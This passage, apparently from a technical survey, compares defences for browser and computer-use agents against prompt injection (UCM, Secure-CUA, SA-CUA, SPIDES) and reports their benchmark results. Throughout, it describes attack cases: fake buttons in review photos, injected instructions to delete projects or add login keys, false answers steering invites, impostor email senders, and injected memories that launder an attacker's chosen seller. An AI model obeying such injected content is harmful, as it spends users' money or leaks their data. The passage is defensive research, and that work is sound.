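SAFEFLOW, a protocol from June 2025, was an early attempt to apply information-flow labels to visual input. It assigns labels by source, so a screenshot of the laptop page would get a single label covering both the shop's buttons and the customers' reviews. The later designs can label the buttons and reviews separately, but they need the DOM or the accessibility tree because they can't tell from the pixels alone which parts of an image are trusted.

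UCM can hide an image, whatever it shows, if the image belongs to an element marked as untrusted. For example, a customer's photo of a fake "Buy now" button would be hidden along with the rest of the review. If the operator forgot to mark the photos, the planner would see the fake button.

SPIDES and Prismata give the agent text instead of screenshots, so an altered image can't affect the planner. That protection ends if the developer adds screenshots to help the agent navigate. Villa and colleagues say image attacks would still work against a Prismata agent that also uses images. They suggest applying the DOM's labels to the matching regions of a screenshot, but they haven't built this.

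SA-CUA works with screenshots. It draws a filled rectangle over each untrusted element and also hides any area that has no entry in the accessibility tree. This hides most of what appears on a canvas, which is an area where a program draws its own graphics, such as a map or a game. If the agent can't obtain a readable tree, it tries three more times and then stops the task. Stopping gives an attacker nothing, but it also means the agent can't do useful work in programs that don't provide a readable tree.

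Gaps in the tree also cause problems on ordinary shopping sites. Seip and colleagues found that Amazon and Booking.com hide the visible price from the accessibility tree and put a copy for screen readers in a collapsed element beside it. SA-CUA's exception for prices can't uncover a price that has no entry in the tree, so an agent looking for the cheapest laptop may see a black box where the price should be.

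Missing entries only make the agent less useful, but wrong coordinates can be dangerous. Seip and colleagues found that the office suite LibreOffice reports every control below its menu bar as higher on the screen than it really is, by exactly the height of the bar. Uncovering a trusted button at the reported position would reveal whatever was above the button, which might be untrusted text. SA-CUA corrects this error and another that affects window title bars. It also keeps unrelated elements hidden where their areas overlap. An unnoticed positioning error in a program could still expose the wrong part of the screen.

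Labelling pixels without a tree would be harder still. A model might recognise from its position among the reviews that a "Buy now" button is only a customer's photo of one, but the model would have to read the untrusted screen, and a successful attack on it could change the labels. For programs that provide only pixels, a developer who wants a guarantee can keep the planner from seeing the screen, as CaMeL-CUA does, and accept that the agent will complete fewer tasks.

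## How can an agent use untrusted content without being steered by it?

An agent looking for the best-reviewed laptop needs some information from the reviews, such as how many stars each customer gave, so the reviews can't all stay hidden behind placeholders. But whoever wrote a review may have chosen the answer the agent gets from it. UCM therefore restricts the form of the answer. Secure-CUA also fixes what the agent will do with each possible answer before any model reads the review. SA-CUA lets the agent act on an answer only if it matches an independent source.

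### Questions with restricted answers

In UCM, the masking system that Nikolić and colleagues built, the planner can send a quarantined model a question about any hidden element. It has to name the element and the type of answer it expects, which can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from a list that the planner supplies. For numbers, it also has to set a minimum and a maximum. A question about one review might look roughly like this:

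```
ask(element="review-text:3",
    question="How many stars does this customer give the laptop?",
    type=int, min=1, max=5)
```

The quarantined model reads the review and writes its reasoning and an answer. The software around it discards the reasoning and passes the answer to the planner only if it is a whole number from 1 to 5. A review containing an instruction to open the account settings can change the number, but none of its words can reach the planner.

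Half of the 100 tasks on the researchers' ten test websites need hidden content, such as the number of votes on a forum post. UCM's agents completed as many of these tasks as undefended agents did with each of three planners. Their median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of an undefended agent, and the increase was larger when the task needed hidden content.

Restricted answers can't supply free text. On a working copy of GitLab, the agents declared four of 41 kinds of task unsolvable, including one that asked for the name of a project's most active contributor. Nikolić and colleagues then let the quarantined model return text if the user approved each answer. UCM's agents then did as well as undefended ones, but the protection depends on the user reading each answer carefully.

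None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against UCM with correct labels. In these attacks, the agent's task was to read a GitLab issue and post one comment if the issue mentioned critical data loss and a different comment if it didn't. When an injection failed, another model could use the target agent's reasoning to rewrite it, for up to five rounds.

All twelve attack goals, such as deleting a project or adding a login key, required actions that the user hadn't requested. An attacker could have made the agent post the wrong comment with just a false "yes", but the test didn't count that as an attack.

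### How much a false answer can decide

Nikolić and colleagues tested what false answers could do by having a model play an attacker who could choose any answer of the right type. Most of the attacks it found on GitLab only made the agent repeat or abandon its task, but two affected security.

In one attack, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague, Marko, to the repository `dotfiles`. UCM hides repository names because users write them, so the planner asks whether each repository in turn is called "dotfiles" and picks the first that gets a "yes". If the attacker's repository gets a false "yes", the agent invites Marko to the wrong repository. In the other, the user wants to add a colleague, `stefan01`, to a project. The attacker registers a username that begins with "stefan", so that it appears in the search results, and chooses the rest of the name to mislead the quarantined model.

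Both attacks would be difficult in practice, because the attacker has to anticipate the user's task and fit the misleading text into a name. But they support Seip and colleagues' objection that one bit of untrusted information can be enough to make the planner take the wrong branch.

Several answers together can decide much more than one. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes/no answers, so ten answers can distinguish 1,024 outcomes, enough to pick out any single laptop from a catalogue of that size. UCM allows up to five questions about each element and up to ten options in each list, so choices from lists alone can return 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations from one review. A number with a wide range can carry more.

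These limits make it hard to pass a long instruction to the planner. They do much less to reduce the harm an answer can cause, because that depends on the decision the answer is used for. If the agent has narrowed its choice to two laptops, one false bit is enough to make it buy the wrong one.

UCM also sends each hidden element to the quarantined model in a separate call, so an injection in one review can't affect the answers about the others. Suppose a laptop has 40 reviews and the planner averages their ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. One hostile review can change its own rating by at most four stars, which moves the average by at most 4/40 = 0.1 stars. If the site had put all the reviews in a single hidden element, that one review could determine the whole answer.

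Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate repository before acting, and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering. That should work when the genuine repository is also in the list, because the answer for it will be "yes" too. It wouldn't help against a seller who posts enough fake reviews to change the average, but such a seller would also mislead human customers.

### Deciding what to do with an answer before reading it

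UCM's planner can decide what to do next after it receives an answer. *Secure-CUA* treats this as a separate gap, because restricting an answer's type doesn't restrict its later influence. In the paper's system, the planner has to make that decision before any model reads the untrusted content.

At each step, the planner sees the page with its untrusted regions masked. It then writes a short program, called an action transaction, that chooses only the next action. The program states which regions to ask about, what type each answer must have and what the agent will do in each case. If regions 12 and 15 hide the listings of two laptops, the program might look roughly like this:

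```
a = query(12, "What is this laptop's average review score?", float)
b = query(15, "What is this laptop's average review score?", float)
if a >= b:
    emit(Click("the laptop link in region 12", anchor=12))
else:
    emit(Click("the laptop link in region 15", anchor=15))
```

An interpreter runs the program and sends each question to a quarantined model, which receives only the region the question is about and any larger masked region around it. The `emit` command ends the program and returns one action. After the click, the planner receives the new page, again masked, and writes another program.

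A false score can make the agent open the wrong laptop, but not the account settings, because neither branch includes opening them.

The program can calculate with numbers and use yes/no answers in its branches. Free text stays in an opaque variable. The program may compare that text with words the planner has already written, type it into a field or return it to the user. It may not use the text to describe what to click. Each program can ask at most 32 questions. If the page, or a region the program has asked about, changes before the click, the surrounding software cancels the step and gives the planner a standard error message that contains nothing from the page.

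### Generation integrity and grounding integrity

In the running example in *Secure-CUA*, a shop owner called Bob asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page contains the review, an advertisement and a form with two fields, Title and Description. The review may contain an instruction to paste it into Title, and the agent may obey. Or the agent may correctly choose Description, but the advertisement may mislead the model that finds the field on the screen, so that the agent clicks on Title. The paper defines separate requirements for choosing the field and for finding it on the screen.

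Generation integrity covers the choice of action. Let o_T be the trusted part of the screen and o_U the untrusted part. The requirement is:

```
Generate(request, history, (o_T, o_U)) = f_act(o_T, f_end(o_U))
```

Here, f_end determines what information the agent takes from the untrusted part, and f_act determines what action it builds from that information. The planner fixes both functions before any model reads o_U, and the equation has to hold whatever the attacker puts there. For Bob's task, the functions are:

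```
f_end(o_U)    = v        (the text of the review)
f_act(o_T, v) = Type("Description field", v)
```

The review can contain any text, including an instruction to use the Title field. The agent will type that instruction into the Description field along with the rest of the review.

Grounding integrity covers the step from the chosen action to the screen. Let a be the action, and d the object that it describes, which in this case is the Description field. Target[…] stands for the object that the agent's clicks and keystrokes actually reach. The requirement is:

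```
Target[Ground(a, (o_T, o_U))] = Target[Ground(a, o_T)] = d
```

The agent has to reach the right field whatever the untrusted part of the screen contains. Secure-CUA gives its grounding model only the masked screen, the type of action and the description of the target. The surrounding software inserts the review after the coordinates are final. It also masks the review in later screenshots so that the planner can't read it inside the shop's own form.

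An agent can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second, as happened in four of five runs of the attack that used a fake moderator's notice against CaMeL-CUA.

The paper proves by induction that if both requirements hold at every step, they hold for the whole run, even if the attacker adapts the page during the run. The proof assumes that all attacker-controlled content is labeled untrusted and that the surrounding software works correctly. It also assumes that the grounding model finds the right object on the masked screen. Masking prevents an attacker from misleading that model, but the model can still make mistakes on its own.

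Neither equation requires the answer to be true. A false review score satisfies generation integrity as long as it affects the action only through the program's branches. Some influence also reaches later steps, because the planner sees which action the agent took and which page came next. Ten two-way choices can produce 1,024 different histories, and the planner's next program may depend on which one it sees. The attacker still can't show the planner any text, and can influence it only through choices the planner has already written into a program.

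### How well Secure-CUA completes tasks

The tests used 400 WebArena tasks, 100 each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration site and GitLab. Each agent attempted every task five times with each of three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are the averages that *Secure-CUA* reports:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Time per task compared with undefended |
| --- | --- | --- |
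| Undefended | 55.12% | 1 |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | About 3 times |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | Slightly under 3 times |

These runs included no attacks, so the results show how useful Secure-CUA is but give no direct evidence of how well it resists attacks. Its security depends on the proof and on labels that the researchers wrote by hand, with 18 rules for the forum and 123 for the shop's administration site.

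Secure-CUA lost only 1.57 percentage points on average, which is impressive for a design with such strict separation, but results varied widely. With Gemini, it did better than the undefended agent on all four sites, including by 20.4 points on the administration site. The paper suggests that dividing the work between several models makes crowded pages easier to handle. With Claude Opus 5, however, Secure-CUA did up to 13.4 points worse than the undefended agent.

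The comparison with CaMeL-CUA probably exaggerates the benefit of planning one step at a time. CaMeL-CUA used the older GPT-5 as its planner in every test, while Secure-CUA planned with the three newer models. Since CaMeL-CUA's results depend heavily on its planner, a newer planner might have narrowed the 40-point gap, though it would still have had to write the whole program in advance.

Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens than the undefended agent. About one in five of its programs asked a question about untrusted content, and the average was 11 questions per task. Of the questions, 47.6% requested free text, which UCM can return only with the user's approval. The share of tasks that need free text may be smaller, because a planner can request text when a simpler answer would do. In one of the paper's examples, the program requests the username on each forum post and compares it with the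 target username, although a yes/no question would have been enough.

### Checking an answer against an independent source

Both UCM and Secure-CUA let the agent act on an answer that may be false. SA-CUA, built by Seip and colleagues, is stricter. Its quarantined model also returns typed values, but the planner receives each one as an opaque variable. The agent can report that value to the user straight away. But the value must pass a check that it can't influence, called robust endorsement, before the planner can read it or use it in a consequential action.

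Suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured output to the terminal, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Checking that the string is a valid package name isn't enough, because a malicious package would have a valid name too. Asking another model whether `termcolor` is the right package wouldn't be robust either, because the model would have to read the name, and an attacker could register a package whose name contains an argument for choosing it.

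SA-CUA splits the check into two stages:

1. A component that never sees the name from the forum works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. The planner might list five suitable packages that it already knows, or another model might answer the question from memory.
2. Ordinary software compares the name from the forum with the expected ones, using a fixed rule for equality. If it matches, the value becomes trusted and the planner can read it.

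An attacker who changes the package name in the post can make the check fail, but can't make the agent install an arbitrary package. If the planner listed five packages, the attacker can at most influence which of those five the agent installs.

The right source depends on the value. These are some of the checks in Seip and colleagues' tests:

| Value found in untrusted content | Independent source |
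| --- | --- |
| A colleague's email address | The user's contact book |
| The sender of an invoice | A trusted file that lists open invoices |
| A version number of Node.js | The official list of releases |
| A repository that the user described but didn't name | A new search on GitHub with words from the user's request |
| A program in Ubuntu's software archive | The archive itself, because only trusted maintainers can add to it |

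The last check wouldn't work for `termcolor`, because anyone can add a package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Finding a name there proves only that the package exists.

SA-CUA can also use a trusted value to decide which part of the screen to uncover. In one test, the user asks the agent to send a sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the inbox contains two messages signed with that name, one of them from an impostor. An undefended agent sent the report to the impostor. SA-CUA gets Lisa's address from the contact book and uncovers only the message whose sender matches it exactly.

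Commands take more checking because they have several parts. SA-CUA splits a command into the program it runs and the values it uses, checks each part, and rebuilds the command from the parts that pass. In one example, a forum comment contains instructions to stop the computer's printing service before downloading a repository. The planner has already declared that the task needs permission to download and write files. SA-CUA allows the download because an independent search finds the same repository, but it blocks the command to stop the printing service.

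An agent can still complete its task after a check fails. In another test, a forum thread gave a plugin's address with one letter of the owner's name changed. The address didn't match the one a model recalled from its training, and a GitHub search confirmed the recalled address. The agent then installed the genuine plugin.

All this requires a request specific enough to check against. If the user says "follow the instructions on screen", the untrusted content defines the whole task and leaves nothing independent to check against. A classifier therefore reads the request before the agent starts and asks the user to clarify it if necessary. The user then has to think about the task only at the beginning and doesn't have to approve individual values later.

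### How SA-CUA compares with simpler designs

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA against an undefended agent and their own adaptation of CaMeL-CUA. In the first two rows of the table, the pages contained attacks. In the "replaced values" tasks, the attacker substitutes a false value of the same type. The figures are the percentages of user tasks that each agent completed with Qwen3.8-27B as its planner:

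| Tasks | Undefended | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted from RedTeamCUA | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Replaced values | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Small set from OSWorld, no attacks | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| From UCM's ten websites, no attacks | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA, while more than 40% succeeded against the undefended agent in each of the first two groups. An agent can often complete a RedTeamCUA task while also carrying out the attacker's instruction, so the undefended agent's 95.4% includes many runs a user would consider disastrous. When an attack replaces a value, an agent that accepts the false one usually fails the user's task. SA-CUA failed about half of those tasks, but never harmfully. Most of its failures were in the email program Thunderbird, where it completed only 8% of tasks.

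The RedTeamCUA comparison favoured SA-CUA in one way. When SA-CUA's classifier rejected a vague request, the researchers automatically gave SA-CUA a clearer version, while the other agents got only the original. But SA-CUA's lead was about as large on the other tasks. SA-CUA completed 98.7% of tasks and CaMeL-CUA 37.3% when the request named the exact value and procedure, compared with 83.3% and 9.0% when the request only described what to do.

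The last row of the table shows how much useful work SA-CUA loses. UCM's agents lost almost none in Nikolić and colleagues' tests on the same ten websites, but those tests used different planners. UCM's agents also had correct labels from the start and could act on restricted answers without checking them. SA-CUA failed some tasks because there was no independent source. It failed others because the agent ran out of turns looking for controls that its masks had hidden, such as a button for sorting flights by price.

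To measure what endorsement adds, Seip and colleagues built a version of SA-CUA that works more like UCM. They removed the endorsement tools, let typed answers reach the planner directly and allowed clicks in masked regions. In a single run with Qwen, 1.5% of the RedTeamCUA attacks and 3.8% of the replaced-value attacks succeeded against this version. Compared with the matching run of full SA-CUA, task completion rose from 80.0% to 98.5% on the RedTeamCUA tasks but fell by 5.1 to 23.8 percentage points on the other four groups of tasks, including those adapted from WASP. The endorsement tools also uncover hidden controls, such as a comment box, and without the tools the agent needed more steps and failed more often.

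On that evidence, masking alone prevents most of these attacks, and endorsement stops the remaining few. The comparison isn't an exact test of UCM, because the version tested could also return package names and web addresses, which UCM's restricted types exclude. It also doesn't measure the worst case, because it used attacks written in advance, and in the replaced-value tasks the agent also had access to the correct value. A determined attacker might do better against unchecked answers, but against SA-CUA a false value would still have to match the independent source.

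SA-CUA is also expensive to run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, its planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on successful tasks. The ratio falls to 4.2 if repeated text is counted at the discounted rate many providers charge. Much of the difference comes from the long instructions that explain the endorsement tools.

### Values that no other source can confirm

One task from UCM's websites asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market, using the correct account number. That number appears only in untrusted content on the bank's page, so SA-CUA has nothing to compare it with and can't make the payment. The undefended agent completes the task. UCM could pass on an account number made up only of digits, but it couldn't detect whether an attacker had replaced it.

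The independent sources can be wrong too. Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as a reference even though anyone can publish code there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. They also trust the planner's own knowledge, which may be out of date and is unlikely to cover a package released last week.

Even a perfect source can confirm only what it already contains. In the `termcolor` example, the planner could have named a suitable package without opening the forum. The post is more valuable when it recommends something the planner could not have named, but such a recommendation is also the hardest to check. Endorsement is therefore more useful for catching substitutions, such as a false address for a known colleague, than for learning something new from a stranger.

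Seip and colleagues give buying a laptop as an example of this problem, because the agent can often check the user's conditions only against what the seller has written. Finding the best-reviewed laptop is even harder, since the reviews are themselves the evidence. The agent could check the number of processor cores on the manufacturer's website, but no independent source can confirm whether this shop's customers liked the keyboard. SA-CUA can still read the reviews and tell the user which laptop has the best ones, because reporting a value isn't a consequential action, but the user would then have to choose the laptop. With UCM or Secure-CUA, the agent could choose the laptop and go on to buy it, but fake reviews could determine which one it bought.

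## When should a click, a keystroke or a page visit be allowed?

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, is a compromise between SA-CUA and UCM. The agent may read a review, but after that it needs the user's approval for any action that could use their account.

The tool's name isn't enough to tell whether a click, keystroke or page visit should be allowed, so SPIDES checks what the agent has already read, what it is about to send, and which site will receive it.

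### One label for everything the agent has read

SPIDES keeps a single label for the agent's context, which is everything the planner has read during the task. It hides any content that would make that label more restrictive. On the laptop page, it hides the reviews and the saved card number.

As in FIDES, the planner can pass a hidden value to a quarantined model without changing the label, or open the value and read it. Opening it updates the context's integrity level, I, and its set of permitted readers, R:

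```
I(context) becomes I(context) ⊔ I(variable)
R(context) becomes R(context) ∩ R(variable)
```

Neither change can be undone during the task, so opening one review counts against allowing every later action, even those the review did not influence.

Each tool call carries the context label, combined with the label of any variable the planner puts into the call.

### Two policies

SPIDES takes its two policies from FIDES. The trusted-action policy holds if neither the context nor the call's arguments contain untrusted information. The permitted-flow policy holds if the receiving site may read everything that the call could reveal. For a site with origin o, this means:

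```
o ∈ R(context) ∩ R(arguments)
```

R(arguments) contains only the readers common to all the variables in the call. If a call fails the policy that applies to it, SPIDES asks the user.

Placing an order must satisfy the trusted-action policy. Typing into a form without submitting it only sends data, so it needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. One is enough because an attack that leaks data needs both an attacker who influences the decision and a recipient who shouldn't have the data, and each policy rules out one of these.

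Suppose the user asks the agent to enter their home address in a new shop's delivery form. The shop isn't on the list of sites allowed to read the address, but the context is trusted, so SPIDES allows the transfer on the assumption that the user wants it. If the agent has opened a stranger's review, though, an attacker may have chosen what it types, so SPIDES lets it type private data only into sites allowed to read that data.

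Requiring an action to satisfy both policies would block the delivery form, but accepting either one means that SPIDES protects private data from attackers and not from the agent's own mistakes. An agent with a trusted context could type the card number into a forum by mistake, and SPIDES would allow it. In SOPBench's tests without an attacker, the agent copied private text from an iframe into the surrounding page. SPIDES's rules would allow this too if both sites had labelled their content as trusted.

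### Why trusted sites get the stricter rule

Zverev and colleagues applied the policies to sixteen of Playwright's tools. The user's list of trusted sites decides which rule applies to most of them:

| What the agent does | On a trusted site | On any other site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the page, waits, switches tabs or checks the browser's logs | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Types or selects an option without submitting | Either policy | Either policy |
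| Opens an address, clicks, presses a key, submits a form or answers a dialog box | Trusted-action policy | Either policy |
| Runs its own code in the browser | Blocked | Blocked |

SPIDES is stricter about the sites that the user trusts because an action is consequential only if it can use the authority of the user's account, and SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted sites. A click in a shop where the user has an account can place an order on that account. A click on an unknown site can't do this, though it can still send data to that site's owner.

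SPIDES treats the user as logged in on every trusted site, even when the agent is only browsing a shop's catalogue. Checking whether the user is actually logged in would be more precise, but this is hard to track because the agent may enter a password, another company's sign-in service may log the user in, or two subdomains may share a login cookie.

Page visits need a rule because a web address can carry data to the site that receives it. When the agent opens an address, SPIDES checks its origin. For a click, SPIDES checks the origin of the element, not where the click leads. If clicking "Buy now" makes the shop contact a payment company, SPIDES still treats the click as one in the shop. Zverev and colleagues leave everything that happens afterwards to the site's operator and the browser's existing protections.

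The looser rule for typing assumes that websites do nothing consequential until the user submits a form. That is reasonable for a checkout page, but some shared online documents save each keystroke and show it to everyone else who has the document open.

### Buying the laptop with and without reading a review

If the user names the laptop they want, the agent can leave the reviews hidden. If the user wants the best-reviewed one, the agent may open a review to compare them. This is what the rules then allow:

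| Next step | Reviews hidden | One review opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the shop's page again | Allowed | Allowed |
| Click "Buy now" | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Fill in the saved card number | Allowed | Allowed, because the shop may read it |
| Click "Place order" | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Open a page on an unknown site | Allowed | Allowed, unless the agent has also opened the card number |

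If the reviews are hidden, the agent completes the purchase on its own. Once it has opened a review, it needs the user's approval even to follow a link to another laptop in the same shop. This stops a false review from causing a purchase without the user's knowledge, which none of the rules based only on origins or network requests could do, but the user still has to notice that the review is false.

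The agent could reduce the number of approvals by having the quarantined model compare the reviews and put the winning laptop's name in a variable. Submitting that name to the shop's search box would need approval, because the name is an untrusted argument. But the agent's context would stay trusted, so the agent could then click the first result and buy it without asking again. The user would be asked to approve only the search, and is less likely to think carefully about that than about a payment.

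*Optimizing Agent Planning* describes another way to reduce the number of approvals. When its agent, PRUDENTIA, opens a text, it can ask the user to endorse it. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. SPIDES has no such step. However, endorsement makes the whole text trusted, so a user who overlooks an injection near the end of the email endorses that too.

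### Labels for coordinates

SPIDES gives the agent a text version of the page, so the software can look up the origin of any element the agent clicks. An agent that works from screenshots gives only coordinates. Seip and colleagues give those coordinates the label of the screen region they fall in. SA-CUA allows a click only in regions that its masks leave visible. For example, the agent can click a shop's "Buy now" button but not a customer's photo of one, because a mask hides the photo.

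The check depends only on where the click lands, so the agent can't avoid it by finding the coordinates another way. A drag has to start and end in visible regions. For keystrokes, the element in focus has to be visible, with exceptions for window shortcuts and the terminal. The terminal gets its own mask after a command that may print something the user didn't write, such as a downloaded file.

When SA-CUA refuses an action, it gives the planner a fixed explanation that never quotes the page. It doesn't ask the user to override the refusal. The agent has to find another way to proceed or get the hidden element endorsed.

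This rule treats a click that places an order the same as a harmless click, because all the shop's own buttons are in trusted regions. It is safe only because SA-CUA's planner hasn't read any untrusted text that could influence which button it presses. SPIDES lets its planner read such text, so it also needs the context label.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes pages that change between the agent's last look and its click. An overlay can appear over the intended button and receive the click, so the software has to check the label of whatever is at those coordinates when the click happens. That check would not catch a price that rises above the user's limit while the button stays where it was.

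### The worst-case adversary

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages in total, because existing benchmarks lacked ordinary tasks that require moving data between sites. The user's trusted list includes 16 of these sites.

Of the 56 ordinary tasks, 22 involve moving data between sites, and 15 require the agent to decide what to do based on something it reads along the way. Half of the 56 attacks aim to cause an unauthorised action, and half aim to leak private data. The attacker's content is in users' posts and messages in 29 cases, in an iframe in 16 and on a site the attacker runs in 11.

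Most security tests give a real model an injection and record whether the model follows it, so the result depends on both the defence and how well that model resists that wording. MicroNet removes most of the model's influence by assuming a worst-case adversary. Once an injected instruction reaches the planner, the test software replaces the planner's next choice with a fixed series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The attack then succeeds unless the defence stops those calls.

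The method works for the 50 attacks that contain instructions, but not for the other six, which supply false data, such as a wrong value that the task relies on. The software can't predict which tool call will depend on that value, so it lets the real model respond. More convincing false data might therefore do more damage than these six attacks did.

Zverev and colleagues ran every test five times with each of five models. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Depending on the model, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM and 53.2% to 73.2% against SOPGuard.

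UCM stopped every attack that contained an instruction, but between 43.3% and 63.3% of the false-data attacks succeeded. This weakness has little effect on UCM's overall attack success rate because MicroNet has only six kinds of false-data attack. Even if all of them had succeeded every time, the overall rate would have been 10.7%. A modified version that hid the quarantined model's answers from the planner stopped all six kinds as well, but it couldn't act on what the answers said.

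These are the percentages of ordinary tasks that each agent completed, combining the paper's separate results for tasks that do and don't depend on what the agent reads:

| Model | Undefended | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 85.7 | 42.9 | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 48.9 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 69.3 |
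| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 56.1 | 82.1 |

With three of the models, SPIDES scored between 5 and 11 percentage points lower than no defence. It scored higher with the two Opus models, partly because their provider's safety filters sometimes blocked attachments containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding those attachments from the main model. That advantage could disappear if the provider changed its filters.

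SPIDES also had an advantage over UCM, which never asks for approval, because a simulated user approved every request during the ordinary tasks. For a fairer comparison, Zverev and colleagues added approval requests to the other defences until all the defences gave the same guarantees. They then measured the share of tasks each agent could complete with a limited number of approvals, a metric from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. With up to eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and UCM with every model.

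Running SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent.

### What the 0% depends on

The result follows from the design of SPIDES, which never lets an agent with an untrusted context carry out a consequential action without approval. If every label is correct and the user refuses every bad request, the attacks in MicroNet cannot succeed. The test is useful for showing that the software enforces its rules, but it provides little evidence of how often the labels or the user would be wrong in practice.

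The user's list of trusted sites has to be right, as do the operators' labels. Suppose the user leaves their bank off the list. SPIDES then treats the account balance as public and a click on "Transfer" as an action that only sends data. After opening an injection, the agent could send the balance to an attacker's site or make the transfer, and SPIDES wouldn't ask for approval.

SPIDES also can't distinguish between recipients on the same site, because its list of readers contains only the user and whole origins. On a social network, a private message to a friend and a public post go to the same origin, so the permitted-flow policy treats them alike.

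The trusted-action policy usually makes up for this. In the MicroNet attack that tried to publish a user's recovery email address, SPIDES's rules would let the agent type the address into the public profile, because both belong to the same site. But the agent then has to click "Save changes", which requires a trusted context. The attack failed in all 25 runs. On a site that publishes text as the agent types it, there would be no later click to block.

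The last assumption is that the user makes no mistakes. When an attack led to an approval request, the simulated user refused it. For the false-data attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the attacker's data had influenced the request, and the simulated user refused if it had. The results don't show how many attacks SPIDES stopped by hiding the injection and how many failed only because the simulated user refused.

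### How carefully people check

People can probably handle SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals in one task, but an agent may do many tasks in a day, and 27 tasks would bring about 50 requests.

The largest test of how people respond to permission requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

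The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic classifier to replace these requests, and reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the gap between 13.6% and the perfect score of MicroNet's simulated user is too large for these caveats to explain fully.

Some users stop checking the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

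People also make mistakes when they have few requests to consider. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

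| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

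More information helped, although it roughly doubled the time each decision took. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance in a study this small. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were probably more alert than usual because half the requests were unsafe.

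A SPIDES request to approve "Buy now" has the same problem as the request to send the file. The click looks the same whether the user chose the laptop or a fake review led the agent to it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) adds that a confirmation that relies on the page's own label for a button also repeats the attacker's framing. SPIDES tracks which variables the agent has opened, so a better request could tell the user that the agent read a customer's review before choosing this laptop, and show the review. Zverev and colleagues didn't test requests with real users.

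Fewer approval requests would also help. The agent often triggers them by opening hidden values, which it did 1.10 to 2.73 times per task on average. SPIDES doesn't show its planner any labels, whereas PRUDENTIA gives its planner the labels and policies and requires it to justify opening a variable. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. The same approach might work in a browser.

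People welcome some interruptions. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap is probably because plans are wrong more often than single commands, but it also suggests that people consider a request when it presents a real choice. For the laptop, asking the user once which model to buy would be more useful than asking about every click that leads to the order.

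## How can stored memories keep the label of their source?

SPIDES, the system that Zverev and colleagues built for browser agents, keeps its context label for one task. That is too short for agents that keep notes between sessions, as many now do. Suppose the shopping agent compares laptops on Monday and reads a review that advises regular customers to order from a seller called TechBarn. It saves a note in its own words, "User orders laptops from TechBarn". Three weeks later, the user asks for a second laptop. In the new session, the agent retrieves the note, treats it as the user's preference and orders from TechBarn. The agent hasn't opened a review in this session, so its context is labelled trusted and no rule stops the purchase.

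Provenance laundering occurs when an agent rewrites untrusted content in its own words and stores it without the untrusted label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that contains an instruction to resume a particular workflow whenever the agent sets up a monitor. The model that condenses the page into a memory stores the instruction as a "user workflow memory", which gives it more authority than the page it came from.

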